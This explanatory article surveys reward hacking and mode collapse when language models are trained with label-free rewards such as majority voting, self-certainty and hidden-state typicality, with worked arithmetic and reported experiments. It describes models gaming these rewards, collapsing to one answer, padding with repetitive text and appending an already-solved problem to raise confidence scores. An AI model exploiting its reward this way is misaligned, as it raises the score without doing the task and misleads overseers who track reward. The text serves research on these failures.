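# Reward hacking and mode collapse in reinforcement learning with label-free or self-referential verifiers

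## What does it mean to train a model without labels, and to hack the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics the scoring rule usually compares the final answer with a known correct one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained much of their skill from it. Its drawback is that somebody has to supply a trusted answer, or label, for every training problem.

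Label-free training uses no trusted answers. The score is based on the model's own output, for example how many of its attempts end in the same answer or how much probability it gave to the words it wrote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model of about 7 billion parameters, on the problems of AIME 2024 (a US mathematics competition) without their answers. Accuracy on those same problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes how, with longer training, the score can keep rising while accuracy falls, sometimes until the model answers every problem the same way.

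### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training. At the start of each step, the policy generates a group of rollouts for each prompt in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm most of this work uses, sampled 64 rollouts per question, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32. A reward function then gives each rollout a number, often 1 or 0.

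What counts is how a rollout's reward compares with the rest of its group. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, and the difference is the rollout's *advantage*: above zero for better than average, below zero for worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the DeepSeekMath algorithm, also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of rollout *i* = (reward of rollout *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

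The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. The group mean replaces that network.

Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages when nearly all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, because the standard deviation is then small. If seven of eight rollouts score 1 and the last scores 0, the last has a mean-centred advantage of −0.875, which the division turns into about −2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, since it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and proposes dropping the division. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the weight of questions that the model almost always gets wrong, where a rare success may be a valuable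 signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the mean-centred version matches another common method, RLOO (which compares each rollout with the average of the others), up to a constant factor (8/7 for eight rollouts). Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, so the arithmetic below applies to their experiments too.

The algorithm then updates the model. For each rollout, it computes the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage, adds up the results over the batch and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. Rollouts with positive advantages tend to become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to the update, because every advantage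 in it is zero.

Many runs also penalise *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeekMath used 0.04 and Shafayat and colleagues 0.001. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the reference is itself replaced by the latest policy from time to time, so the penalty there restrains recent drift more than total distance. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* leaves the penalty out altogether. Its argument is that the penalty exists to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks answers stays accurate wherever the policy goes. That is reasonable when the answers are known. It does not carry over to label-free rewards, whose accuracy depends on how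 the model behaves. In the mathematical analysis of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the influence of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as β shrinks.

### Eight rollouts, two rewards

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and eight rollouts answer 15, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 9 and 9. A *gold reward* compares each final answer with the trusted reference answer. A *majority-vote reward* gives 1 to every rollout whose answer is the most common in the group and 0 to the others. The mean gold reward is 0.25 and the mean majority-vote reward is 0.5, which gives these mean-centred advantages:

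| Final answer | Rollouts | Gold reward | Gold advantage | Majority-vote reward | Majority-vote advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

The gold reward pushes 12 up and every other answer down. The majority vote pushes 15 up and pushes 12, the correct answer, down as hard as 9. GRPO's division changes the sizes of the advantages (to +1.73 and −0.58 under gold, and to +1 and −1 under the vote) but not their signs. If training continues until all eight rollouts answer 15, every majority-vote reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the reward on this prompt can no longer move the model back towards 12.

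This is a bad case because half the rollouts made the same mistake. When rollouts make different mistakes, a wrong majority vote does less harm, because most wrong rollouts also differ from the majority answer and still correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". At the start of their AIME 2024 run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The 92% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because with accuracy near 13%, a rule that gave 0 to every rollout would be right about 87% of the time and would teach the model nothing.

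The example also considers only one prompt, whereas a real update combines the gradients from many. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared gold and majority-vote updates computed from the same responses. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output on the Qwen3 models they tested. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base (256 prompts with 16 rollouts each), 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. To a first-order approximation, the majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of those prompts. A single wrong vote therefore has little effect on the output for its own prompt, and the danger is many wrong votes that push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues describe the match between the two updates as local. It held at every checkpoint they examined,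 but the run trained on gold rewards still ended with higher held-out majority accuracy.

### Why agreement is evidence, until training rewards it

Label-free rewards measure how a response relates to a model, so these measurements can change when the model changes, whereas an answer's correctness depends on the problem and stays the same whichever model produced it. *Agreement* is the share of rollouts that reach the same final answer. *Confidence* is how strongly the model's probabilities favour particular tokens (the word pieces that make up its text), and a *certainty reward* rises with it. *Typicality* is how close a response lies to the centre or bulk of its group, and a *typicality reward* rises with it.

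These can pick different winners from the same eight rollouts. The vote picks 15. A rollout that ends in 9 might have the highest token probabilities. A very crude measure of typicality, distance from the average of the eight numbers (12.75), would pick the two correct rollouts by luck. Confidence can also mean different things. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability of the text the model actually produced from the spread of its predictions over all possible next tokens. They warn against reading either as the probability of being correct without further calibration or grounding.

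Before training, agreement among a model's attempts at a problem is some evidence that their shared answer is correct. There are usually many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones match. Rewarding agreement makes it weaker evidence, because training then increases agreement directly, and an answer may be common only because earlier steps rewarded it for being common.

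Shafayat and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an optimal policy under the majority-vote reward gives the same response to every input. If a policy solves each problem in six attempts out of ten, the correct answer wins the vote in a large group, and the average reward is about 0.6. A policy that answers 15 to every problem gets a reward of 1. The reward therefore favors the second policy, although training may not find it, or may find it only slowly.

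Researchers used agreement and confidence as substitutes for labels long before they used them in reinforcement learning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces certainty rewards back to entropy minimisation (2004), which trains a classifier to make confident predictions on unlabelled data, and to pseudo-labelling (2013), which treats a classifier's confident predictions as labels. Self-consistency voting, introduced for language models in 2022, samples many solutions and keeps the most common answer. Other researchers soon fine-tuned models on the winning answers, though typically for one round or a few, according to Shafayat and colleagues. Reinforcement learning takes a new vote from the current policy at every step, so the labels can improve as the model improves but can also drift with it.

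### Reward hacking and mode collapse

A *proxy reward* is the reward that training optimises in place of the intended goal, which here is correctness. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the intended result, or that harm it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when it is strongly optimised.

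Reward hacking is hard to define precisely. In an early attempt at a formal definition, Skalse and colleagues (2022) found that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which almost no practical reward does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, meaning the behaviour before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the base policy does, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as training a model on the exact opposite of the true reward, which would lower the true reward but which nobody would call hacking, because the reward was never a plausible proxy. In one of the paper's cases, a traffic simulator, average speed tracks short commutes under ordinary driving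 but stops tracking them once an algorithm maximises speed.

Majority voting fits the first half of the definition well when the untrained model's votes are often right. The second half is stricter than everyday usage. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 50% and then falls to 40% while the proxy reward keeps rising. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' test, this run would not be hacking, because 40% is still above the starting point. The fall does count as hacking in the broader sense, and it is worth detecting because the model was better earlier in the run. Detecting it requires an *audit set*, a set of problems with trusted answers that are used only to measure accuracy and never to compute the reward.

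*Mode collapse* is the concentration of the policy on few outputs. It can happen within one prompt, where repeated sampling keeps returning the same answer, or across prompts, where different problems receive the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) calls the second form "global mode collapse". Collapse within a prompt can happen without reward hacking. If 12 had won the vote, the same training would have concentrated the policy on 12, reducing variety but improving accuracy. *Sharpening* is the general name for moving probability towards responses or answers that are already likely under the model, and it helps when the most likely answer is correct. Collapse across prompts produces wrong answers whenever the problems have different correct answers.

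Several measurements separate these cases. *Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's output probabilities are. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct, and *maj@k* is the accuracy of the most common answer among *k* samples. In the worked example, a quarter of the eight rollouts are correct, but the majority answer is wrong. If training moved all the probability to 15, pass@8 on that problem would fall to zero.

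Mode collapse is also different from *model collapse*, which usually refers to the loss of quality and variety when developers train successive models on text that earlier models generated. Reinforcement learning can cause mode collapse in one model during a single run. The terms are not used consistently, though, and "model collapse" is what He and colleagues call failure during reinforcement learning.

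### Which rewards are label-free, and which are self-referential?

A *label-free reward* needs no reference answer or human judgement for the prompt. A *self-referential verifier* is a scoring rule whose score depends on the model being trained, through its samples, probabilities, internal states or judgements. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other.

| Reward | Needs a reference answer for the prompt? | Depends on the model in training? |
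|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted answer | Yes | No |
| VeriFree, RLPR | Yes | Yes |
| Program execution, proof checking | Not always | No |
| Cross-Model Entropy | No | No |
| Majority vote, certainty, typicality, self-grading | No | Yes |

Programs and proof checkers can score a response without a stored answer. In an example from He and colleagues, finding an antiderivative may be hard, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at sampled points. The proof assistant Lean can check a new formal proof, and its verdict does not shift as the policy changes. But people may have written the tests that a program must pass, and Yang and colleagues point out that an accepted proof does not show that the formal statement captures the original problem.

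VeriFree and RLPR need labels, though they are easy to mistake for label-free methods because they don't use a separate verifier. VeriFree, introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), samples a chain of reasoning, appends the reference answer, and uses the model's probability of that answer as the reward. In the worked example, reasoning that leads towards 15 would normally receive a low reward, because the model would give a low probability to the reference answer, 12, after it. When only one answer string is correct, the method has the same expected objective as the gold reward, with less noise in the gradient estimate.

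*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, because multiplying them makes the score too sensitive to a single token. If the first of three probabilities changes from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold, but the average rises only from about 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the reward reflects what the reasoning added. Both methods use the policy's probabilities, but they score an answer that comes from outside the policy, so the policy cannot raise its reward by settling on an answer of its own.

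*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores a response by its average log-likelihood under a separate model, with no reference answer, so the policy cannot earn reward merely by agreeing with itself. The score is still a proxy, and it rests on the assumption that responses with high likelihood under the second model are likely to be correct or good. This is close to rewarding typicality, but what counts as typical depends on another model's predictions rather than the policy's own group of rollouts.

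## What do label-free rewards measure?

A majority-vote reward uses only the final answers in a group. A certainty reward uses the model's token probabilities, and the typicality reward described below uses vectors from inside the network. Each reward relies on an assumption that links what it measures to correctness. Each also has a *degenerate optimum*, a behaviour that would earn the highest reward without attempting the problem. The early gains depend on the assumption, and the degenerate optimum matters more as training continues.

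### Agreement

The simplest agreement reward is the majority vote, which gives 1 to rollouts with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Zuo and colleagues call their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains on the test questions themselves. Shafayat and colleagues use the same rule in self-rewarded training (SRT). Both methods assume that separate attempts agree on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one.

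TTRL takes a majority vote over 64 sampled responses per question and trains on 32 of them. Training made 80 passes through AIME 2024 (30 problems) and 10 through MATH-500 (500 competition problems). Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

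Training can raise a model's accuracy above its initial majority accuracy, because the algorithm takes a new vote at every step. On AMC, another US mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its initial majority accuracy with 16 samples. But the gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They attribute this to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the harder problems.

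Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish responses within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest level, the average response length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, many responses must have approached or reached the limit, and a response that is cut off before its final answer counts as wrong.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one. Their method, EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization), sorts the rollouts into clusters with the same meaning:

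reward of rollout *i* = rollouts in its cluster / rollouts in the group

Simple text-matching rules compare the final answers to mathematics problems. For open-ended questions, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model checks whether two final answers mean the same thing, so the method also works where identical wording is rare.

In the group of eight from the previous section, four rollouts answered 15, two answered 12 (the correct answer) and two answered 9. The table compares that group with one in which the correct answer is a close second. The advantages are divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

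| Group | Answer | Rollouts | Vote reward | EMPO reward | Vote advantage | EMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Original | 12 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Original | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Close second | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.77 |
| Close second | 12 (correct) | 3 | 0 | 0.375 | −1 | −0.26 |
| Close second | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −1 | −2.32 |

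In the original group, the two methods give the same advantages. In the other group, EMPO still pushes the correct answer down, but only about a quarter as hard as the vote does. The vote treats all answers below first place the same, which is one of the limitations that *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. That paper also proves that a vote reward carries no more information about correctness than the response itself does. The same is true of any score computed from the response, including a gold reward, so the theorem does not show how much information a vote loses in practice.

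EMPO's average reward over a group is the sum of the squared cluster shares, which is 0.375 for the original group. This equals the chance that two rollouts drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have the same meaning. It reaches 1 when every rollout falls in one cluster, so always giving the same answer is a degenerate optimum for both EMPO and the majority vote. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that a model could exploit the reward by settling on confident but wrong answers without careful reasoning. As a precaution, they train only on prompts where the group's *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the cluster shares, is neither too high nor too low.

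*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with EMPO on 20,000 unlabelled mathematics prompts. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with gold answers. (The conference version reports a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%.) On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32.1% to 50.1%. But the same model reached 46.8% without EMPO training when the prompt included five worked examples. For the 3B model, the five examples did slightly better than EMPO (35.3% against 34.1%). Much of the measured gain on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from the model learning how to respond to the prompt.

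Nobody has a general test for when the assumption behind voting holds. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still described the lack of a formal framework for this as an obstacle to designing such methods.

### Certainty

A certainty reward can score text that has no short final answer to extract, because it does not compare answers. It relies on the model being more confident when it is right. According to Yang and colleagues, rewarding low entropy is informative only if the untrained model already gives useful probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question.

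*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from a uniform spread over all tokens. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EM-RL, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, both of which reward low entropy. RLSC, another method in the catalogue by He and colleagues, rewards the probability of the whole response.

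In the formulas below, *p* is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and *U* is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | average over tokens of KL(*U* ‖ *p*) |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | −(average over tokens of the entropy of *p*) |
| Sequence log-probability | EM-RL | sum over tokens of log *p*(token produced) |
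| Sequence probability | RLSC | product over tokens of *p*(token produced) |

Self-certainty and token entropy use the whole next-token distribution at every position, while the two sequence rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. In describing EM-RL, He et al. divide both of its rewards by the number of tokens, but Yang et al. do not.

That division changes which behaviour the reward favours. A product of token probabilities favours short text, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. If every token in a 100-token solution has probability 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. A 10-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a product of about 0.001, some 37 times higher, even though each token is much less probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum but leaves the ranking unchanged.

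Averaging the log-probabilities removes the reward for brevity but rewards padding. The 100-token solution averages −0.105 per token. If the model adds 200 tokens of repetition, each with probability 0.99, the average rises to −0.042, although the solution is the same. Rewarding low average token entropy also encourages padding, because the next token in a repeating loop is almost certain.

Zhao and colleagues observed both effects. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on raw log-probability, response length and accuracy dropped sharply. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the per-token average, responses grew too long and performance degraded. The two runs used different models, so they are not a controlled comparison, but response length changed in the expected direction in each. With negative token entropy as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates.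 The untrained model already produced many repetitive responses, which the reward then reinforced.

RLSC also rewards agreement. Its objective is the average probability that the policy assigns to its own samples, which equals the chance that two independent samples match word for word. A degenerate policy that produces the same text for every prompt reaches the maximum of 1. EMPO rewards answers that match in meaning, so their wording can vary.

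Self-certainty differs from entropy in how it treats unlikely tokens. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy is 0.17 and self-certainty is 2.08 (in natural logarithms). If the top probability rises to 0.9997 and the others fall to 0.0001 each, entropy drops to 0.003, close to its minimum of 0, and self-certainty rises to 5.52. A policy can raise self-certainty without limit by pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens toward zero, even when the top token is already almost certain to be chosen.

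Intuitor nevertheless did well in its first tests. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor for one pass (roughly 58 updates) over the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The table compares the results with those of GRPO trained on gold answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and CRUXEval-O contains short programs whose output the model must predict.

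| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO with gold answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor scored slightly lower on mathematics but higher on code, which neither method had trained on. The LiveCodeBench gain depended on the KL penalty. The score was 15.3% with the default β of 0.005 but 8.1% without the penalty, which was below the untrained model's score. CRUXEval-O scores improved with or without the penalty.

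Random rewards of 0 or 1 severely damaged the same model, so the gains depended on which signal was used. The assumption still held after Intuitor training, when correct responses to MATH-500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones.

Agarwal and colleagues report that EM-RL performed as well as or better than GRPO and RLOO on a 7B Qwen model, though those two methods were trained on 60,000 labelled examples. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together while RENT trained on AMC and MATH-500. They also found that confidence near the end of a response tracked accuracy better than confidence near the beginning, and infer that most of the improvement comes from the final tokens. These results support the assumption that confidence tracks accuracy, but only for the length of those runs. In longer runs, He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell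 with every reward of this kind they tried.

A policy can learn to exploit a self-certainty reward when the scorer is frozen. Zhao and colleagues computed the reward with a fixed copy of the untrained model. At around the 100th update, the policy learned to add a second problem, already solved, after its answer to the one in the prompt. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. The extra text presumably raised average self-certainty because it was easy to predict. The exploit did not appear when the current policy computed the reward, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents such exploitation.

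Zhao and colleagues' experiments with larger models weaken that conclusion. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the original Intuitor settings made this worse, and the model's behaviour collapsed almost at once. The scorer was changing with the policy, which may help but did not prevent the collapse by itself. Training became stable after they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per problem.

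VIGOR, a newer reward, measures certainty indirectly. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, feed each finished response back through the model and compute the gradient of its log-likelihood. Responses with smaller gradients earn higher rewards, on the assumption that they fit the current policy better. The average gradient tends to shrink as a response gets longer, so the method multiplies the gradient's norm by the square root of the number of tokens. It then converts the scores to ranks within the group. Trained on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.31% more on mathematics and 1.91% more on code with VIGOR than with Intuitor. Text that the model predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so very predictable text is a degenerate optimum for VIGOR too.

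### Typicality

In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reward responses for being close to the centre of their group. Their method, Latent-GRPO, compares *hidden states*, the vectors that a network computes on the way to its next-token probabilities. It uses the final hidden state at the last token, on the theory that this vector summarises the whole response. They assume that correct solutions end in similar states, while wrong ones scatter because they go wrong in different ways.

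For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses and take the hidden state at the last token of each.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Average the eight vectors and rescale the average to length 1. This is the first estimate of the centre, or *centroid*.
4. Measure each response's distance *d* from the centroid, and let σ be the standard deviation of the eight distances. Give each response a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), and recompute the centroid as the weighted average, again rescaled to length 1.
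5. Repeat step 4, five times in all.
6. Score each response by its closeness to the final centroid, then rescale the scores so that the closest response gets 1 and the farthest gets 0.

The weights make the centroid resistant to outliers. If six responses lie at distance 0.2 and two at distance 1.0, σ is about 0.35, and each distant response gets roughly 1/55 the weight of a near one. The calculation is the same whether the six near responses are right or wrong, so what Zhang, Ma and colleagues call a "truth centroid" is a robust estimate of where most of the group lies.

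The evidence that correct responses cluster comes from 1,000 rollouts on GSM8K, with GPT-4o judging which were correct. The 913 correct rollouts had a mean distance of 0.249 from the centroid, and the 34 incorrect ones had a mean distance of 1.029. But more than 90% of the rollouts were correct, so the centroid would lie among them even if correct responses had no special tendency to cluster. A better test would be a problem on which most rollouts share the same wrong answer. If those rollouts formed the tight cluster, they would earn a higher reward, as they would under majority voting. The correct responses also form the core in the paper's plots for other models and datasets.

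The accuracy results are mixed. After training on GSM8K, Latent-GRPO beat a gold reward at all three model sizes tested, for example by 82.34% to 79.87% with Qwen3-4B. On MATH, it beat the gold reward by 78.51% to 42.14% with Qwen3-1.7B, but the gold baseline looks faulty because it left the 1.7B model well below the 0.6B model (55.63%). This comparison also does not include the untrained models' accuracy.

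A second experiment does include them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained on a mixture of reasoning datasets and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Untrained | GPT-4o judgement as reward | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.54% | 36.00% | 37.24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.12% | 61.50% | 61.60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.54% | 80.00% | 81.92% |

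Latent-GRPO reduced the smallest model's (0.6B) accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.6% to 67.3%, though the model improved on AIME 2025. The MATH-500 drop contradicts the paper's statement that Latent-GRPO consistently maintains or surpasses the base models' performance. Training with GPT-4o's judgements hurt the 0.6B model even more, so the typicality reward may not be the only cause.

The paper does not track diversity during training. An appendix lists pass@k among the metrics for the two AIME benchmarks, but the results give a single score for each and do not compare values of *k*. They also omit policy entropy and the number of distinct answers. The paper reports training for two passes over the data, with 2,000 to 4,500 problems in the single-dataset experiments. The published results therefore cannot show whether the policy concentrates on fewer responses, or what would happen in a longer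 training run.

The formula does give a reason to check, although this is an inference that Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not test. The rescaling in step 6 gives at least one response in every group a reward of 1 and at least one a reward of 0, unless all the distances are equal. Suppose eight responses lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. Their rewards fall from 1 to 0 in equal steps, and their mean-centred advantages fall from +0.5 to −0.5. Distances of 0.1000, 0.1001 and so on up to 0.1007 would produce exactly the same rewards and advantages, although their spread is a thousand times smaller.

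When a majority vote is unanimous, every rollout gets an advantage of zero, so that prompt's rewards no longer change the policy. Latent-GRPO keeps rewarding the most central response and penalising the least central one, even when all eight give the same answer and differ only in wording. Its reward depends only on the last token, so the natural degenerate optimum is a policy whose responses all end in the same hidden state, perhaps through a stock closing phrase. Two things limit this pressure. The advantages sum to zero, so their effects largely cancel when the responses are nearly identical, and the method's KL penalty (β = 0.1) keeps the policy near its starting point.

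GRPO's division by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in any continuous reward, including Intuitor's self-certainty. Dropping that division would solve the problem for Intuitor but not for Latent-GRPO, which stretches the rewards to the full range before dividing. VIGOR's conversion of scores to ranks has a similar effect, because the gap between first and last place is the same however close the scores are.

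## What happens when training runs for a long time?

Shafayat and colleagues used their majority-vote method, SRT, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems taken mostly from a competition-training website. Each step used 16 problems, so one pass over the data took about 1,090 steps. They also trained the same model on the same problems with gold rewards, and tested both versions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

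The accuracy of the SRT and gold-trained models rose together for the first few hundred steps. SRT peaked between steps 400 and 600, at roughly twice the untrained model's accuracy and three quarters of what gold training eventually reached. Its accuracy then fell on all three tests, while the gold-trained model kept improving slowly. As SRT's accuracy fell, its majority-vote reward and its KL divergence from the untrained model both jumped, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

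After 1,200 steps, the model gave the final answer 1 to every problem, along with a few unrelated tokens. One test prompt asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight). The untrained model worked through it step by step. The collapsed model wrote "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. It replied to a question about number bases with a row of slashes and the answer 1. The words around the answer were close to random, so the model's token probabilities were spread widely even though its answers were all the same. A majority vote counts only final answers, so the random text didn't reduce the model's reward.

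The same thing happened to Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer and larger model, when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on DAPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also collapsed on the 12,000 easier problems of the MATH training set, but only after more than two passes. It did not collapse in ten passes over 919 old AIME problems. But those ten passes took only about 570 steps, and the DAPO run was still near its peak after that many.

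### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

He et al. trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems with five different rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. One pass through the problems took about 270 steps. Majority-vote rewards matched or beat gold rewards early on, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

They also tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of individual rewards that match the gold reward. Because of "Lucky Hits", this can be high early in training even when many votes are wrong. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree on a wrong answer, all their rewards are wrong. Reward accuracy therefore falls as agreement on wrong answers grows, as it did in this run.

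The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Slow decline.** Majority vote and self-certainty lost accuracy gradually and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Shrinking answers.** Sequence probability produced ever shorter responses.
- **Repetition.** The two rewards that average over tokens (negative token entropy and average log-probability) led the model to pad its responses with repeated text.

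The last two are the failures that the formulas for these rewards predict.

He and colleagues then varied four settings, one at a time, to see whether better tuning would prevent the decline. *Temperature* controls how random the sampling is. *Mini-batch size* is the number of problems in each gradient update. Each step sampled rollouts for 64 problems, so a mini-batch of 1 meant 64 successive updates from rollouts that were increasingly out of date. With the majority vote, the results were:

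| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values made the votes unstable; 1.2 stayed stable for longer but peaked lower |
| Mini-batch size | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| KL penalty (β) | 0 or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and within 220 at 16; stable for the whole pass at 8 or fewer |

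The last row is surprising, because a vote among 32 rollouts is statistically more reliable than a vote among eight. He and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a larger vote also pushes the model more strongly towards the majority answer.

Finally, they combined the most stable settings and kept training. The model still collapsed at around step 1,000, after nearly four passes through the training data. They first say that this may reflect a fundamental limitation and later call collapse inevitable. The later claim goes beyond their evidence, since the extended run covered only one small model on one dataset. Their appendix also describes self-certainty as a partial exception, because its accuracy neither collapsed nor improved much when they varied the number of rollouts. The extended run shows that tuning delayed this model's collapse by several hundred steps but did not prevent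 it.

### Correct working, wrong answer

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on 1,024 science questions. Test accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output. The collapsed model could still solve the problems.

They print two rollouts from step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution with a given concentration from 100 g of water. The model correctly works out that it needs 0.2 moles at 342 g per mole, or 68.4 g, and then gives its final answer as 0. The other question asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model derives the right formula, τ₀/*k*, and again answers 0. Both rollouts received the full reward of 1, because all the other rollouts also answered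 0. (An appendix gives the length of each run as 496 updates, which does not fit a rollout from step 846.)

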